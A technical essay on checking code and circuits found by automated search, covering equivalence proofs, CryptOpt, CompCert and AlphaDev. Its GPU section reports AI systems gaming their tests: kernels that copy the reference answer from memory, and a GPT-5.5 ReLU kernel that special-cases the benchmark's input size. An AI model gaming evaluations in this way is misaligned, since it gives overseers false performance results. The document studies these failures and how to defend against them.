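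The trimmed circuit fails on 8 + 8. The correct answer is 16, or 10000 in binary, but the circuit drops the first digit and outputs 0. If an engineer runs the equivalence check with no assumption about the inputs, the solver will return one of the 120 input pairs whose sum is 16 or more. If the engineer adds the assumption that both inputs are at most 7, the solver will prove the circuits equivalent.

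The proof guarantees correct results only if that assumption holds. Engineers also have to prove that the circuit feeding the adder can never send it an 8, and they have to redo that second proof whenever they change the feeding circuit or reuse the adder elsewhere. If they don't, the mistake is easy to miss because the proof about the adder remains mathematically valid.

Safety-critical hardware may also need to work correctly when a part fails, so engineers often add parts that don't affect the output in normal operation. For example, three copies of a circuit with a majority vote give the same output as a single copy for every input, as long as all three work. A search that minimizes circuit area could delete two copies and the voter, and the new circuit would still pass an ordinary equivalence check. To prevent this, engineers have to include faults in the specification, perhaps by requiring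 the correct output when any one copy gives a wrong answer. They could also bar the search from editing those parts.

### Multipliers, memory and missing references

A solver can run out of time and return neither a proof nor a counterexample, especially when the two circuits have little in common internally. Adders are fairly easy to check because every correct adder has the same carry into each position. The checker can match these carries from right to left, using each match to prove the next. A 64-bit multiplier is harder because it adds 4,096 single-bit products, and two multipliers that add them in different orders may share very few intermediate results.

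One alternative is to describe each gate by an algebraic equation and prove that the equations together make the output equal the product. This works best on multipliers with a regular layout, which a search may not preserve. Another is to check that each accepted edit leaves the circuit equivalent to the previous version. Together, these checks prove that the final circuit is equivalent to the original, and each one compares two nearly identical circuits. This could be practical for evolutionary search, since the winning programs that Pelleriti and colleagues studied were typically only four to six steps from the starting program.

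Memory can also make equivalence hard to prove. Most digital circuits contain registers, which hold values from one clock tick to the next. If a new design keeps the same registers, engineers can compare the logic between them piece by piece. But a search might add a stage that delays the answer by one tick, or store the same information in another form. The registers then no longer match, and the checker has to consider every combination of stored values that the circuits can reach. With 100 one-bit registers, there could be 2^100, or about 10^30, combinations. Zheng and colleagues note that this explosion in the number of states limits how far formal methods scale.

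The usual solution is an inductive invariant, a statement about the stored values that is true at the start, stays true after every tick and guarantees the property engineers want to prove. Finding an invariant can be very hard, but checking one is much easier because a solver needs to consider only the starting state and a single tick. Neither kind of check shows whether signals arrive on time, so engineers establish that separately by adding up the delays along each path.

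Some new circuits have no trusted reference. Arithmetic circuits rarely have this problem, because "a × b" completely specifies what a multiplier should output. The controller that decides which part of a chip may use a shared connection has no such short specification, so engineers write assertions, such as "every request gets a reply within eight ticks", and test or prove them one at a time.

Language models can now write these assertions too. Zheng and colleagues warn that an assertion may pass the tools' checks without capturing what the designer intended. For example, the assertion about replies holds for any circuit in which requests never occur. A proof would be worthless if the model had attached "request" to the wrong signal.

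### Searches that rely on tests

Verification already accounts for 60% to 70% of a chip project's development cost and schedule, according to estimates cited by Zheng and colleagues. A search that produces thousands of candidates adds to that work, so recent systems for evolving Verilog mostly check them with quick simulated tests, collected in a program called a testbench.

*EvolVE* (Hsin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) treats a circuit as valid if it passes every case in its testbench, then scores it by its area multiplied by its delay. On problems drawn largely from a Taiwanese chip-design contest, the system reduced a combined measure of power, delay and area by 17% on average compared with contestants' designs, and by 66% on one data-compression circuit. *EvoVerilog* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for circuits that minimise both the share of outputs that disagree with the testbench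 and the number of wires and cells. The search can keep a slightly wrong circuit if it is small enough, although the engineer can discard it at the end.

Both systems reward removing any hardware that the tests do not exercise. If a testbench for the 4-bit adder used only numbers up to 7, the search would remove the fifth output bit, even though nobody had decided that larger inputs were impossible.

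Wide circuits have the same problem even when test inputs are drawn at random from the full range. Suppose a search for a fast 64-bit adder finds a design that saves a layer of logic by computing the carry into each position from only the 32 positions to its right. The answer is wrong only when a carry has to travel further, which happens for about one random pair in 550 million. A million random tests would have about a 1 in 550 chance of catching the fault. But the adder would fail whenever a program added 1 to −1. Computers store −1 as 64 ones, so the carry has to travel the full width, and the answer would be about −8.6 billion instead of 0.

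An experienced engineer knows how adders tend to fail and would test −1 + 1. Nobody has that experience with an unfamiliar circuit, but an equivalence check does not depend on it. Nvidia's search could not have produced this adder, because the search rules require every carry to be computed from all the positions to its right.

Where a trusted design exists, engineers can use tests during the search and then check that the selected circuit is equivalent to that reference. They still have to examine the reference, because a proof of equivalence to a faulty one would show only that the new circuit has the same fault. Hsin and colleagues found inconsistencies in the reference circuits and problem descriptions of VerilogEval v2, a standard benchmark for this work, and prepared a corrected version.

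### Searches that demand a proof

*IC3-Evolve* (Miao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) builds proof into the search loop. The system improves a model checker rather than designing circuits. A model checker is a program that looks for inductive invariants to prove that a circuit can never enter a forbidden state. Its speed depends on many small choices, such as which part of the problem to work on next. A language model proposes edits to the code that makes these choices, and the system runs each edited version on a set of benchmark circuits.

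Every answer from the edited checker must come with evidence. If it reports that a circuit can reach a forbidden state, it must supply the sequence of inputs that leads there, which a separate simulator replays. If it reports that the circuit is safe, it must supply the invariant, which a separate program checks. An edit fails if any of this evidence is missing or faulty. Only edits that pass are compared on speed and on the number of problems solved.

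This is a much stricter test than a pass rate, but it covers only the benchmark circuits that the new version solved. An accepted edit could still produce a wrong answer on another circuit. Engineers can guard against this by keeping the same requirement after the search ends and checking the evidence each time they use the tool. A bad edit might then slow them down or leave them without an answer, but the separate checker would reject a false proof. Engineers would need to trust the checking program and give it the right property to check, but they wouldn't need to understand the evolved code or trust the language model that wrote it.

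## Machine code found by search and shipped with a proof

Engineers can divide the work the same way for software, using an untrusted search to generate the code and a trusted checker to accept or reject it. The best-developed examples come from cryptographic arithmetic, where programs are short, speed matters and a wrong answer can sometimes expose a secret key.

### CryptOpt's random search

When a browser opens a secure connection, it multiplies very large numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed prime. The numbers are too long for a processor's 64-bit registers, so the program splits them into pieces, multiplies the pieces and adds up the results with their carries. Compilers, which translate languages such as C into machine instructions, do poorly on this code because they mostly optimise loops and branches, which it lacks. Experts therefore write the fastest versions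 by hand in assembly language, the readable form of machine code.

In *CryptOpt*, Kuepper, Erbsen and colleagues (2023) replaced the expert with a random search for the fastest way to carry out a list of simple operations on a particular processor. The list comes from Fiat Cryptography, a tool that generates it from a description of the arithmetic. The tool's developers proved that the list is correct using Coq, a proof assistant that checks every step of a mathematical proof. All major browsers already use code from Fiat Cryptography.

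1. It generates a random but correct assembly program for the list.
2. It makes one random change. It either moves an operation to another place in the order, after its inputs are ready and before anything needs its result, or swaps the instruction that performs an operation for another that gives the same result.
3. It runs the old and new programs many times on the actual processor, in a random order, and compares their median times.
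4. It keeps the new program unless it is slower, and returns to step 2.

Each search starts from 20 random programs and gives each one 1,000 changes. The fastest then gets another 180,000.

Two small changes shortened an example program that computes Z² + (Y + Z)X + Z from 17 instructions to 11. A processor keeps the carry from an addition in a single bit, which the next addition overwrites, so the original program had to save the carry and add it back later. Moving one addition up by one place let it use the carry immediately, and changing one instruction removed the need to clear the carry bit beforehand.

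### How the checker decides

The checker runs the original list and the assembly program on symbols instead of numbers. After each instruction, it records each register's contents as an expression in the inputs, such as *x* + *y*. It rewrites each expression in a standard form by merging nested sums, dropping zeros and sorting the terms, and it stores identical expressions only once. If one program computes (*a* + *b*) + *c* and the other computes *c* + (*b* + *a*), both results become the same stored expression. The checker accepts the assembly if every output matches.

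Some rewriting rules depend on the size of the numbers. For example, the carry from adding two small numbers is always 0, so the checker computes an upper limit for each expression and uses it to remove carries that can never occur.

Kuepper and colleagues proved in Coq that whenever the checker accepts a program, the program computes the right function. The final theorem refers only to the mathematical description of the arithmetic and a formal model of x86-64, the instruction set of most desktop and server processors, so users don't have to trust the random changes, the timing measurements or the rewriting rules. If a bug in the search produced a wrong program, the checker would reject it. It may also reject a correct program that it cannot prove equivalent, which wastes computing time but does no harm.

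The proof also avoids the statistical problem with choosing the best of many candidates, because whether a program is equivalent to a correct one doesn't depend on how many candidates the search tried. The checker needs to run only once, on the program the search selects.

### What the search gained

Across nine kinds of arithmetic and ten processors, CryptOpt's code was on average 1.74 times as fast as code compiled with GCC and 1.40 times as fast as code compiled with Clang. The results for multiplication varied widely between cryptographic schemes.

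| Scheme | Speed relative to GCC | Speed relative to Clang | Time to check the winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poly1305 | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.07 seconds |
| Curve25519 | 1.16 | 1.25 | 0.29 seconds |
| NIST P-256 | 2.61 | 1.70 | 1.07 seconds |
| NIST P-521 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 3.14 seconds |
| SIKEp434 | 2.43 | 1.70 | 315 seconds |

CryptOpt's advantage nearly disappears against code written by experts. In a complete Curve25519 calculation, substituting its code for the arithmetic in one of OpenSSL's handwritten versions cut the time from 530,000 to 524,000 processor cycles, but in another version the time rose from 455,000 to 461,000. CryptOpt did best on recent Intel processors, for which experts had not yet retuned their code. Its main benefit is that a computer can match an expert in a day or two and supply a proof, which most handwritten assembly lacks.

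Kuepper and colleagues also optimised arithmetic taken directly from Bitcoin's cryptographic library, but they could not verify that version because Fiat Cryptography had no matching list of operations to compare it with. A rule based on origin would not distinguish this unverified code from the verified code that the same search produced.

CryptOpt was a prototype in 2023. More recent work also uses language models. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) cites CryptOpt alongside systems in which they write the proofs.

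CryptOpt gains reliability by searching a narrower range of programs. Henry Massalin's original superoptimiser rejected wrong programs by running tests, and *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018) classes it as unsound, meaning that it could accept an incorrect optimisation. STOKE, a random search tool built by Schkufza and colleagues, can change or delete almost any instruction, so it can find entirely different algorithms, but most of its candidates are wrong. Kuepper and colleagues tried STOKE on the same arithmetic as CryptOpt. Starting from scratch, it found no correct program in three days. When given compiled code to start from, it usually ran out of time or produced invalid or incorrect programs. It succeeded on one function, with code 73% slower than CryptOpt's. Like Nvidia's adder search, CryptOpt considers only changes that should preserve the answer, so it can handle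 programs of more than a thousand instructions.

### SLOTHY and Amazon's proofs

SLOTHY, an optimiser that Abdulrahman, Becker, Kannwischer and Klein introduced in 2022, starts from clear assembly code written by an expert, mostly for Arm processors. It expresses the choice of instruction order and registers as a set of constraints. For example, an instruction cannot start before its inputs are ready, and two values in use at the same time cannot share a register. A constraint solver then looks for an arrangement that takes as few cycles as possible. SLOTHY relies on a model of the processor's timing, whereas CryptOpt measures how fast the code runs on the processor itself. An error in SLOTHY's model would make the code slower but not incorrect.

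The output is hard to read because the solver mixes instructions from different stages of the calculation. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses SLOTHY for parts of s2n-bignum, its library of large-number arithmetic, and proves the resulting machine code correct in another proof assistant, HOL Light. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026) describes these as proofs of deployed code, based on a trusted model of the processor's instructions.

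Engineers can split such a proof in two, first proving that a tidy version of the program computes the right function, then proving that the optimised version always gives the same result. For a new processor, they can run SLOTHY again and redo only the second proof. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) develops a logic for this second kind of proof, and recent HOL Light work on s2n-bignum includes proofs that optimised and tidy routines are equivalent.

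The open-source library mlkem-native uses SLOTHY and HOL Light in the same way for its Arm code. It implements ML-KEM, a standard method for agreeing on secret keys, which should resist attacks by quantum computers. AWS added mlkem-native to its general cryptographic library, AWS-LC, in 2025.

Writing the proofs is still skilled work, and *s2n-bignum-bench* tests whether language models can do it. The benchmark includes safeguards against unsound submissions, because a model rewarded for getting a proof accepted might exploit a flaw in the checking process instead of writing a valid proof.

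### Proving a compiler or checking its output

Ordinary compilers also rewrite programs in ways that nobody reviews line by line. Engineers can build trust in a compiler by proving it correct once for all programs, or by checking each translation separately, which is called translation validation. Alive2, for example, checks changes made by LLVM, the compiler software on which Clang is built.

Suppose a compiler replaces a division with a shift, which moves every binary digit one place to the right and is faster.

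```
before:  y = x / 2
after:   y = x >> 1
query:   find an x for which the two values of y differ
```

If *x* is a 32-bit number that cannot be negative, the solver proves that division and the shift give the same result for every *x*, so the change is safe. If *x* can be negative, the solver returns a counterexample such as −1. Division in C rounds towards zero and gives 0, but the shift rounds down and gives −1.

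Real validators use a slightly looser test than exact equality. C does not define the result of some errors, such as writing past the end of an array, so a compiler may handle them in any way. The compiled program must match the source only where the source has a defined meaning.

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers instead proved in Coq that each of its main translation steps preserves the program's meaning. According to *CompCert* (Kästner, Barrho and colleagues, 2018), the proof has about 100,000 lines and took six person-years. Users get the guarantee without running a new proof for each program, but the developers have to extend the proof whenever they add an optimisation.

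Translation validation suits search better than proving the search program correct, because engineers can change the search without redoing a proof. However, they usually have to trust the validator, including a large solver, and Kuepper and colleagues found that such solvers struggled with the wide numbers used in cryptography. CryptOpt combines the two approaches by checking each output with a validator that is itself proved correct.

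Ordinary compilers are also starting to use solvers to direct optimisation. *Super-Analysis for Aggressive yet Scalable Compiler Optimization* (2026) uses one to prove that some of a program's run-time checks are unnecessary. If the proof does not hold for every run, the compiler finds a condition under which it does and makes a copy of the loop that omits the checks and runs only when that condition is true. To make the proofs easier, the solver uses facts from the compiler's existing analyses, such as the range of a variable. A reviewer would have to ask who has verified those analyses, since one wrong range could cause the compiler to delete a check that the program needs.

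### CompCert in nuclear emergency generators

MTU Friedrichshafen, a German engine maker, builds diesel engines that drive emergency generators at nuclear power plants. If the grid connection fails, the generators power the systems that control and cool the reactor core. A digital controller holds each engine at the required speed or keeps it stopped. The controller's software must comply with IEC 60880, the standard for the most important safety software in nuclear plants.

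MTU used to compile this software with every optimisation switched off, to keep the machine code traceable to the source and to avoid compiler bugs. It also had to assess each new bug found in its compiler and sometimes change its own code in response. After switching to CompCert, MTU allowed optimisation. According to Kästner and colleagues, who include staff of MTU and of AbsInt, the company that sells CompCert, the worst-case response time fell by about 28% and maximum stack memory use by about 40%. These figures compare optimised code with unoptimised code, so they measure the performance MTU had been giving up because it could not trust the optimiser, not whether CompCert optimises better than other compilers.

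The proof covered only part of the path from source code to running engine. MTU needed other evidence for the rest.

| Gap in the proof | Evidence that MTU used |
| --- | --- |
| Preparation of the source files by GCC | A test suite, and coding rules that allow only basic features |
| Parts of CompCert's parsing | A public set of compiler tests |
| Undefined behaviour in the source, such as numeric overflow | Astrée, an analyser that can prove such errors absent |
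| Conversion of assembly into an executable file | Valex, which compares the file with CompCert's assembly |
| Worst-case running time and memory use | Two further analysis tools |
| Behaviour of the whole controller | Tests on a simulator, then on a real engine |

MTU also had to show that Astrée and Valex were themselves reliable, using validation tests, users' experience and evidence about how their makers had developed them.

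MTU's use of CompCert is a useful precedent, although engineers wrote the compiler's optimisations rather than finding them by search. The compiler assigns each value to a register, and no engineer records a reason for each assignment. A proof that the compiler preserves the program's meaning helped MTU certify the controller without that record. The developer of a routine with a CryptOpt-style proof would have a similar argument for the step from specification to assembly, but would still have to fill in the rest of the table.

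### AlphaDev's sorting routines

DeepMind's AlphaDev produced code that reached far more computers, but with much less formal evidence that it was correct. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system treated writing assembly code as a game. On each turn, it used a neural network and a search through possible continuations to choose one instruction to add. It then ran the program on test inputs and based the reward on how well the program sorted them and on the program's length or speed.

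The routines sort only three, four or five numbers, but larger sorting programs call them constantly. AlphaDev sorted three numbers in 17 instructions, compared with 18 in the best human version, and five numbers in 42 instead of 46. It did not improve on the 28 instructions in the human version for four numbers. The saving for three numbers comes from a step that finds the smallest of A, B and C. An earlier step has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough. Like the adder with one bit removed, the shortened step is wrong in general but works correctly where it is used. Here the earlier step is part of the same routine, so tests of the whole routine cover the assumption.

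For routines this small, testing can amount to a proof. The behavior of a program that only copies and compares numbers depends on their order, not their values, so a routine that correctly sorts one example of each order will correctly sort every input. Counting ties, three numbers have 13 orders, four have 75 and five have 541. Mankowitz and colleagues tested all orderings of three numbers this way.

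Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, argue that it is enough to test orders without ties, which would reduce the tests to 6, 24 and 120. But some programs their instructions allow would pass those tests and still fail on ties. Suppose a routine for two numbers copies the first into a spare register if it is smaller, copies the second if that one is smaller, and outputs the register as the minimum. It works for any two different numbers, but if both are 5, it copies neither and outputs whatever was already in the register. The routine for three numbers that Ullrich and Hack print does handle ties correctly, but their argument does not prove that it does.

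### From assembly to the C++ library

DeepMind's engineers rewrote AlphaDev's assembly routines in C++ before adding them to LLVM's standard C++ library. Each user's compiler then translates the C++ back into machine code, so a test of the original assembly does not fully cover what users run.

LLVM's volunteers reviewed the change in public under the title *Introduce branchless sorting functions for sort3, sort4 and sort5*. Early on, Klauser (2022) wrote that he had not yet looked closely at the logic, and O'Dwyer (2022) wrote that he had only glanced at the code. Two weeks later, O'Dwyer noticed that the code might make unwanted copies of the user's comparison function. He was surprised that an existing test had not caught this and asked for a new one. A revision by Gelmi (2022), one of AlphaDev's developers, changed that test file and the main sorting tests. A commenter on the review page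 also warned that the library's sorting tests might be "lacking quite a bit". The problem O'Dwyer found was in how the routine connected to the rest of the library, which a proof about sorting three numbers would not have covered.

Mankowitz and colleagues report that the new routines made sorting five numbers up to 70% faster and sorting more than 250,000 numbers about 1.7% faster. LLVM's maintainers simplified the surrounding code in August 2024 but kept the branchless routines.

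Neri disproved DeepMind's claim that 17 instructions was the minimum by giving a routine with 14. That routine uses a loop, which AlphaDev's does not, but he also gave one with 15 instructions and no branches. The 15-instruction routine uses a small table and several instructions outside AlphaDev's usual set. Ullrich and Hack then searched every program built from copies, comparisons and conditional copies, and confirmed that 17 is the minimum with those instructions, counting the six that load and store the numbers. DeepMind's claim therefore holds for this restricted set of instructions but was false as published.

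Others have also beaten AlphaDev's speed record. In Neri's tests, AlphaDev's routine for sorting three numbers took 6% to 29% longer than his plain C++ version. Ullrich and Hack found and timed all 5,602 of the shortest programs of their kind for sorting three numbers. About 1,500 of the programs they compared were faster than AlphaDev's. Their search took 11 minutes on an ordinary computer to find a routine for five numbers, while AlphaDev took about 17 hours.

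Testing sorting code on every possible input becomes impractical as the list grows. djbsort (2026), a sorting library, comes with tools that prove its compiled code correct for every input, even for lists of 1,024 numbers. Because the tools analyse the compiled code, the proof doesn't depend on trusting the compiler.

AlphaDev also found a routine for decoding integers in Protocol Buffers, Google's data format, that is about three times as fast as the human version for single values. AlphaDev tested the routine on 80 inputs chosen to cover common uses. It had previously produced sorting routines whose correctness a few hundred tests can fully establish, but 80 tests cannot do that for a decoder of 64-bit integers.

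### What these proofs leave out

A program can give the right answer for every input and still reveal a secret through how long it takes to run. Suppose a program compares a 16-byte secret code with a user's guess. One version always compares all 16 bytes, while a faster version stops at the first wrong byte. Both give the same answer for every input, so an equivalence check accepts the faster one, and a search that rewards speed will select it. An attacker who can measure the time precisely can then find the code one byte at a time, in at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses instead of up to 3.4 × 10^38.

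CryptOpt avoids this by design. Fiat Cryptography's code has no branches or memory addresses that depend on secrets, and the random changes do not introduce any. The checker also rejects programs that contain jumps. However, the theorem covers the program's results, not its timing. The HOL Light work on s2n-bignum now includes separate proofs that running time does not depend on secrets. *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) addresses whether a compiler preserves the security of the whole key-exchange method.

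The proofs also depend on a model of the processor. CryptOpt's model describes about 40 instructions, and if it were wrong about how one of them sets the carry bit, the checker could accept a program that fails on a real chip. The theorem also assumes that the calling program supplies valid memory addresses and enough stack space. For a controller like MTU's, engineers also need evidence that the answer arrives on time, which neither CompCert's proof nor CryptOpt's provides.

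The specification may be wrong or serve a bad purpose. CompCert will faithfully compile a program that holds an engine at the wrong speed. Kuepper and colleagues tested CryptOpt on schemes including SIKE, then a candidate for protecting data against quantum computers. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that recovered a SIKEp434 key in about an hour on a single processor core. The attack exploited the mathematics of the scheme, not an arithmetic error, so it works just as well against an implementation whose multiplication is proved correct.

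## GPU programs that passed their tests by exploiting them

A search that uses a proof checker rejects wrong programs. Most searches for fast code use tests instead, and can select a wrong program that passes them. In February 2025, this happened publicly to Sakana AI, a Japanese startup.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

AI models run mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), using small programs called kernels. Researchers usually write a model in PyTorch, a software library with ready-made kernels for common operations. Experts can often write faster kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system for GPUs, but the work is slow and few people can do it.

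Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer automated this work. Language models translated PyTorch operations into CUDA, and an evolutionary search looked for faster versions. Each candidate had to match PyTorch's output on test inputs and was scored on its speed. The tasks came from KernelBench, a public benchmark of 250 problems.

The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes Sakana's claim of speeds "as high as 10—100x faster" than PyTorch's kernels. The original paper, Lange's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, calls the resulting collection "A Verified CUDA Kernel Dataset".

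Outsiders who ran the kernels soon got different results. TechCrunch's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training* reports that one user measured a threefold slowdown, and that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI attributed the problem to a subtle bug in Sakana's code. In a post copied in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana credited a reader, @main_horse, with finding that the system had "cheated". Sakana said in a statement quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* that the search had found a "memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some programs avoid the correctness check.

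Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a common exploit in which the candidate program does nothing. The evaluator first runs a trusted program, whose correct answer stays in the GPU's memory. It then runs the candidate and reads the candidate's answer from the same place. The two answers match, and the candidate finishes very quickly because it does no work.

Sakana apologised, strengthened its evaluator and revised the paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said the real gain would be closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's summary of a Nikkei Asia report. The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, or 1.49 times without the flawed tasks.

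Some of the inflated figures came from correct programs. One task multiplied a matrix by a diagonal matrix, and a program that skipped the zeros ran 51 times as fast as the PyTorch version, which processed them all. Another task used softmax, which turns a list of numbers into proportions that add up to 1. The task applied softmax to one number at a time, so that step always gave 1. The search found a program that used the constant 1 and ran 124 times as fast as PyTorch. The program still contains code for the long calculation that should come before softmax, but it never uses the result. Both programs would pass an equivalence check over ordinary numbers because the fault lies in the tasks. That makes it a validation problem, unlike the case of a program that does nothing, which fails verification.

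### Why search finds these programs

A search discards any program with a mistake the tests catch, but keeps a program with a mistake they miss if it scores well. Engineers' mistakes are not selected this way, because an engineer who forgets a case usually does not know whether the tests cover it, and they often do.

Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 is wrong but passes the tests, and that candidates are independent.

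| Candidates tried | Expected number that pass wrongly | Chance of at least one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.00001 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 20 | 0.0002 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | about 1 in 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

An engineer who submits one design, or revises it 20 times, will seldom encounter such a fault, but a search over a million candidates will encounter about ten. The search will tend to select these faulty programs because skipping part of the work often makes a program faster. If correctness and speed were unrelated, those ten would be unlikely to beat all the correct programs. But if the best correct program is 1.5 times as fast as PyTorch and a program that does nothing is 100 times as fast, the search will select the one that does nothing, even if it is the only wrong program that passes the tests.

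Evolutionary search also makes later candidates depend on earlier ones. The version of Sakana's system that Lange and colleagues describe shows the language models up to five earlier programs that passed, ordered from slowest to fastest. If one of these programs exploits the evaluator, the models are likely to copy the exploit in their next proposals.

Language models can also write an exploit directly, without relying on a chance mutation. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that GPT-5.5 wrote for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The benchmark's test inputs were all positive, and the model's prompt included the original PyTorch code. If an input had the test's exact dimensions, 4,096 by 393,216, the program returned it unchanged, for a reported speedup of 374 times. For any other dimensions,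 it ran a proper ReLU kernel.

### How often wrong programs pass

Zhang, Yu and colleagues asked seven language models to write five programs for each of KernelBench's 250 problems. They repeated the correctness tests with the input values multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. On 35 problems (14%), at least one model produced a program that passed the standard test but failed a new one. Of those 35 problems, 26 were among the 100 simplest.

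Those 35 problems mean that at least 35 of the 8,750 programs passed wrongly, or about one in 250. That is 400 times the rate in the table above, and no evolutionary search was involved. Not all of these programs were exploits. Some calculated variance by subtracting two nearly equal numbers, which works for inputs between 0 and 1 but loses accuracy outside that range.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues cite an earlier check by Zhu and colleagues, which found that KernelBench overestimated correctness by 31% on its simplest problems. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) excluded four of 60 problems because their correctness checks were uninformative, and rechecked every claimed speedup in a separate process. Evaluators can also underestimate performance. A badly written timing loop in that work let the GPU slow down between trials, which led to the retraction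 of a real speedup.

Varying the dimensions of a test's inputs, rather than their values, can also strengthen the test. In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical language-model mistakes in nine programs, all of which passed a benchmark-style test at one fixed size. Tests at varied sizes caught all nine and passed 15 correct programs. One faulty softmax program worked on rows of 256 numbers but failed on rows of three, because it counted the empty slots at the end of a block as zeros. It failed 13 of 30 randomly chosen tests but none of ten that used only regular sizes. Because Sarkar planted the faults himself, his results show what fixed-size tests can miss but don't measure how often models make these mistakes.

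Neither improvement replaces the other. GPT-5.5's ReLU program would pass tests at any size except the one it was written to recognise. The faulty softmax program could pass any number of tests with new values if the rows were always 256 long.

Even both together would leave gaps. After the new-value tests, Zhang, Yu and colleagues had two language models review the 453 surviving programs that were faster than PyTorch. Both models flagged the same six, and manual review confirmed that four were exploits. Such reviewers also make many mistakes. The best one that Lange and colleagues tuned to check numerical correctness was right 73% of the time, which is useful for deciding what to test first but far too low for accepting a design.

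### What equivalence proofs add

Proofs about GPU programs have quickly become practical. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2025) presented Volta as the first equivalence checker for GPU programs. It can verify common machine-learning operations, including matrix multiplication, convolution and several forms of attention.

In *LARK*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) have language models write equivalence proofs, which the proof assistant Lean checks. The strongest of four smaller models proved the correctness of 10 of 12 single-operation kernels written in Nvidia's low-level language, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so for all five kernels that combined several operations. When the researchers introduced one error into each of 42 copies of verified kernels, LARK rejected every copy.

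Requiring such a proof would also rule out the program that does nothing, because the theorem has to hold for every initial state of memory that contains the right inputs. In most of those states, the output area does not already contain the correct answer.

LARK also checks for data races, which tests often miss. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and if one thread reads a memory cell while another writes to it, the result depends on which acts first. Programmers prevent this with a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other. A program with a missing barrier may pass every test on one GPU because its threads happen to run in the right order, then fail on another. Of ten kernels adapted from widely used software, LARK verified nine and found a race in the tenth. That race was harmless because the program discarded the value it read, but random tests could not have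 revealed it.

LARK's proofs treat numbers as exact, so they do not cover rounding or overflow. They also assume unlimited memory, so they would not detect a program that wrote outside its allotted space. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) addresses both problems, with one tool for reasoning about the rounded numbers that GPUs use and another for checking memory safety. On 30 problems, Claude Opus 5 produced 22 programs that passed both checks and GPT-5.6 Terra produced 11.

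Some of the errors they caught are very hard to find by testing. GPT-5.6 Terra's softmax program found the largest number in each row with a standard function that ignores NaN ("not a number"), the value a processor records when a calculation has no valid result. PyTorch's softmax passes NaN on. The two programs agree on every row of ordinary numbers, but in a control system the difference could hide a failed calculation. The model did not fix the error in five attempts.

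These proofs have assumptions too. Browne and colleagues assume that both programs compute exponentials identically, which may be false if one runs on a GPU and the other on an ordinary processor. They rely on the software that translates CUDA into Lean. The proofs also take a lot of computation. LARK's strongest small model processed about 315 million input tokens (pieces of text) for each single-operation kernel it proved in Nvidia's low-level language, so developers are likely to attempt a proof only for the winning program.

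### A more careful evaluator

Google took much more care when it applied AlphaEvolve to encryption software for its TPUs. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a server calculate with data it cannot read, but it is at least thousands of times slower than ordinary computing. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (Gorantala, Tong et al., 2026) describes an evaluator that rejected wrong candidates before rewarding speed.

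1. It compiled each candidate and tested its parts on random inputs.
2. It encrypted random data, ran the candidate on it, decrypted the result and compared it with the expected answer.
3. Where the search could change the encryption settings, it checked that they still gave at least 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack would take about 2^128 steps. It also ran long calculations to check that decryption still worked.
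4. It timed the surviving candidates on real TPUs.

Within 24 hours, the search made a central operation of one encryption scheme 2.5 times as fast. Two operations of another scheme became 1.31 and 1.18 times as fast. Gains of this size are believable for code that experts had already optimised, but a 100-fold gain would not be.

An early version of the evaluator did not test every value of a three-input lookup table, and Gorantala and colleagues had to add the missing cases. With one bit per input, the table has only eight cases, so checking them all is easy. But each case has an enormous number of possible encryptions, and the tests could sample only a few.

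The largest single improvement depends on an assumption about inputs, as did the adder with a missing bit. AlphaEvolve removed a conversion step because the numbers always lay between 0 and 255, which the existing 16-bit format stores exactly. That format would round 257 to 256. Tests that generate valid data will never produce a 257, so they cannot reveal the rounding errors that could occur if an engineer later reuses the code with larger numbers. A proof in LARK's style would also miss the problem because it does not account for rounding.

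A programmer reviews the winning code before Google merges it. Gorantala and colleagues would like to reduce this work by proving that the new code is equivalent to the old, but they call that "currently an unsolved research problem". LARK has since shown that such proofs are possible for many GPU programs, though not for TPU code. Gorantala and colleagues also warn that AI-written code could leak secrets through side channels such as running time. They chose homomorphic encryption as a first case partly because the program handles only encrypted data. The same evaluator would be less adequate for code that handles secret keys directly.

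### Separate tests for acceptance

For one of the encryption schemes, Google hid a set of tests from the language model. This makes it harder for the model to write code aimed at those tests, but every candidate still had to pass them to stay in the search. Because the tests helped select the final program, a regulator could not count them as independent evidence that it is correct.

Independent evidence has to come from tests that played no part in the search. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* measures the problem by scoring code on held-out tasks after agents have optimised it against a proxy that takes less computation. For certification, engineers would freeze the design and then run acceptance tests that someone else had written. They would also run the design in a separate process with access only to its inputs, so that it could not read the answers from memory.

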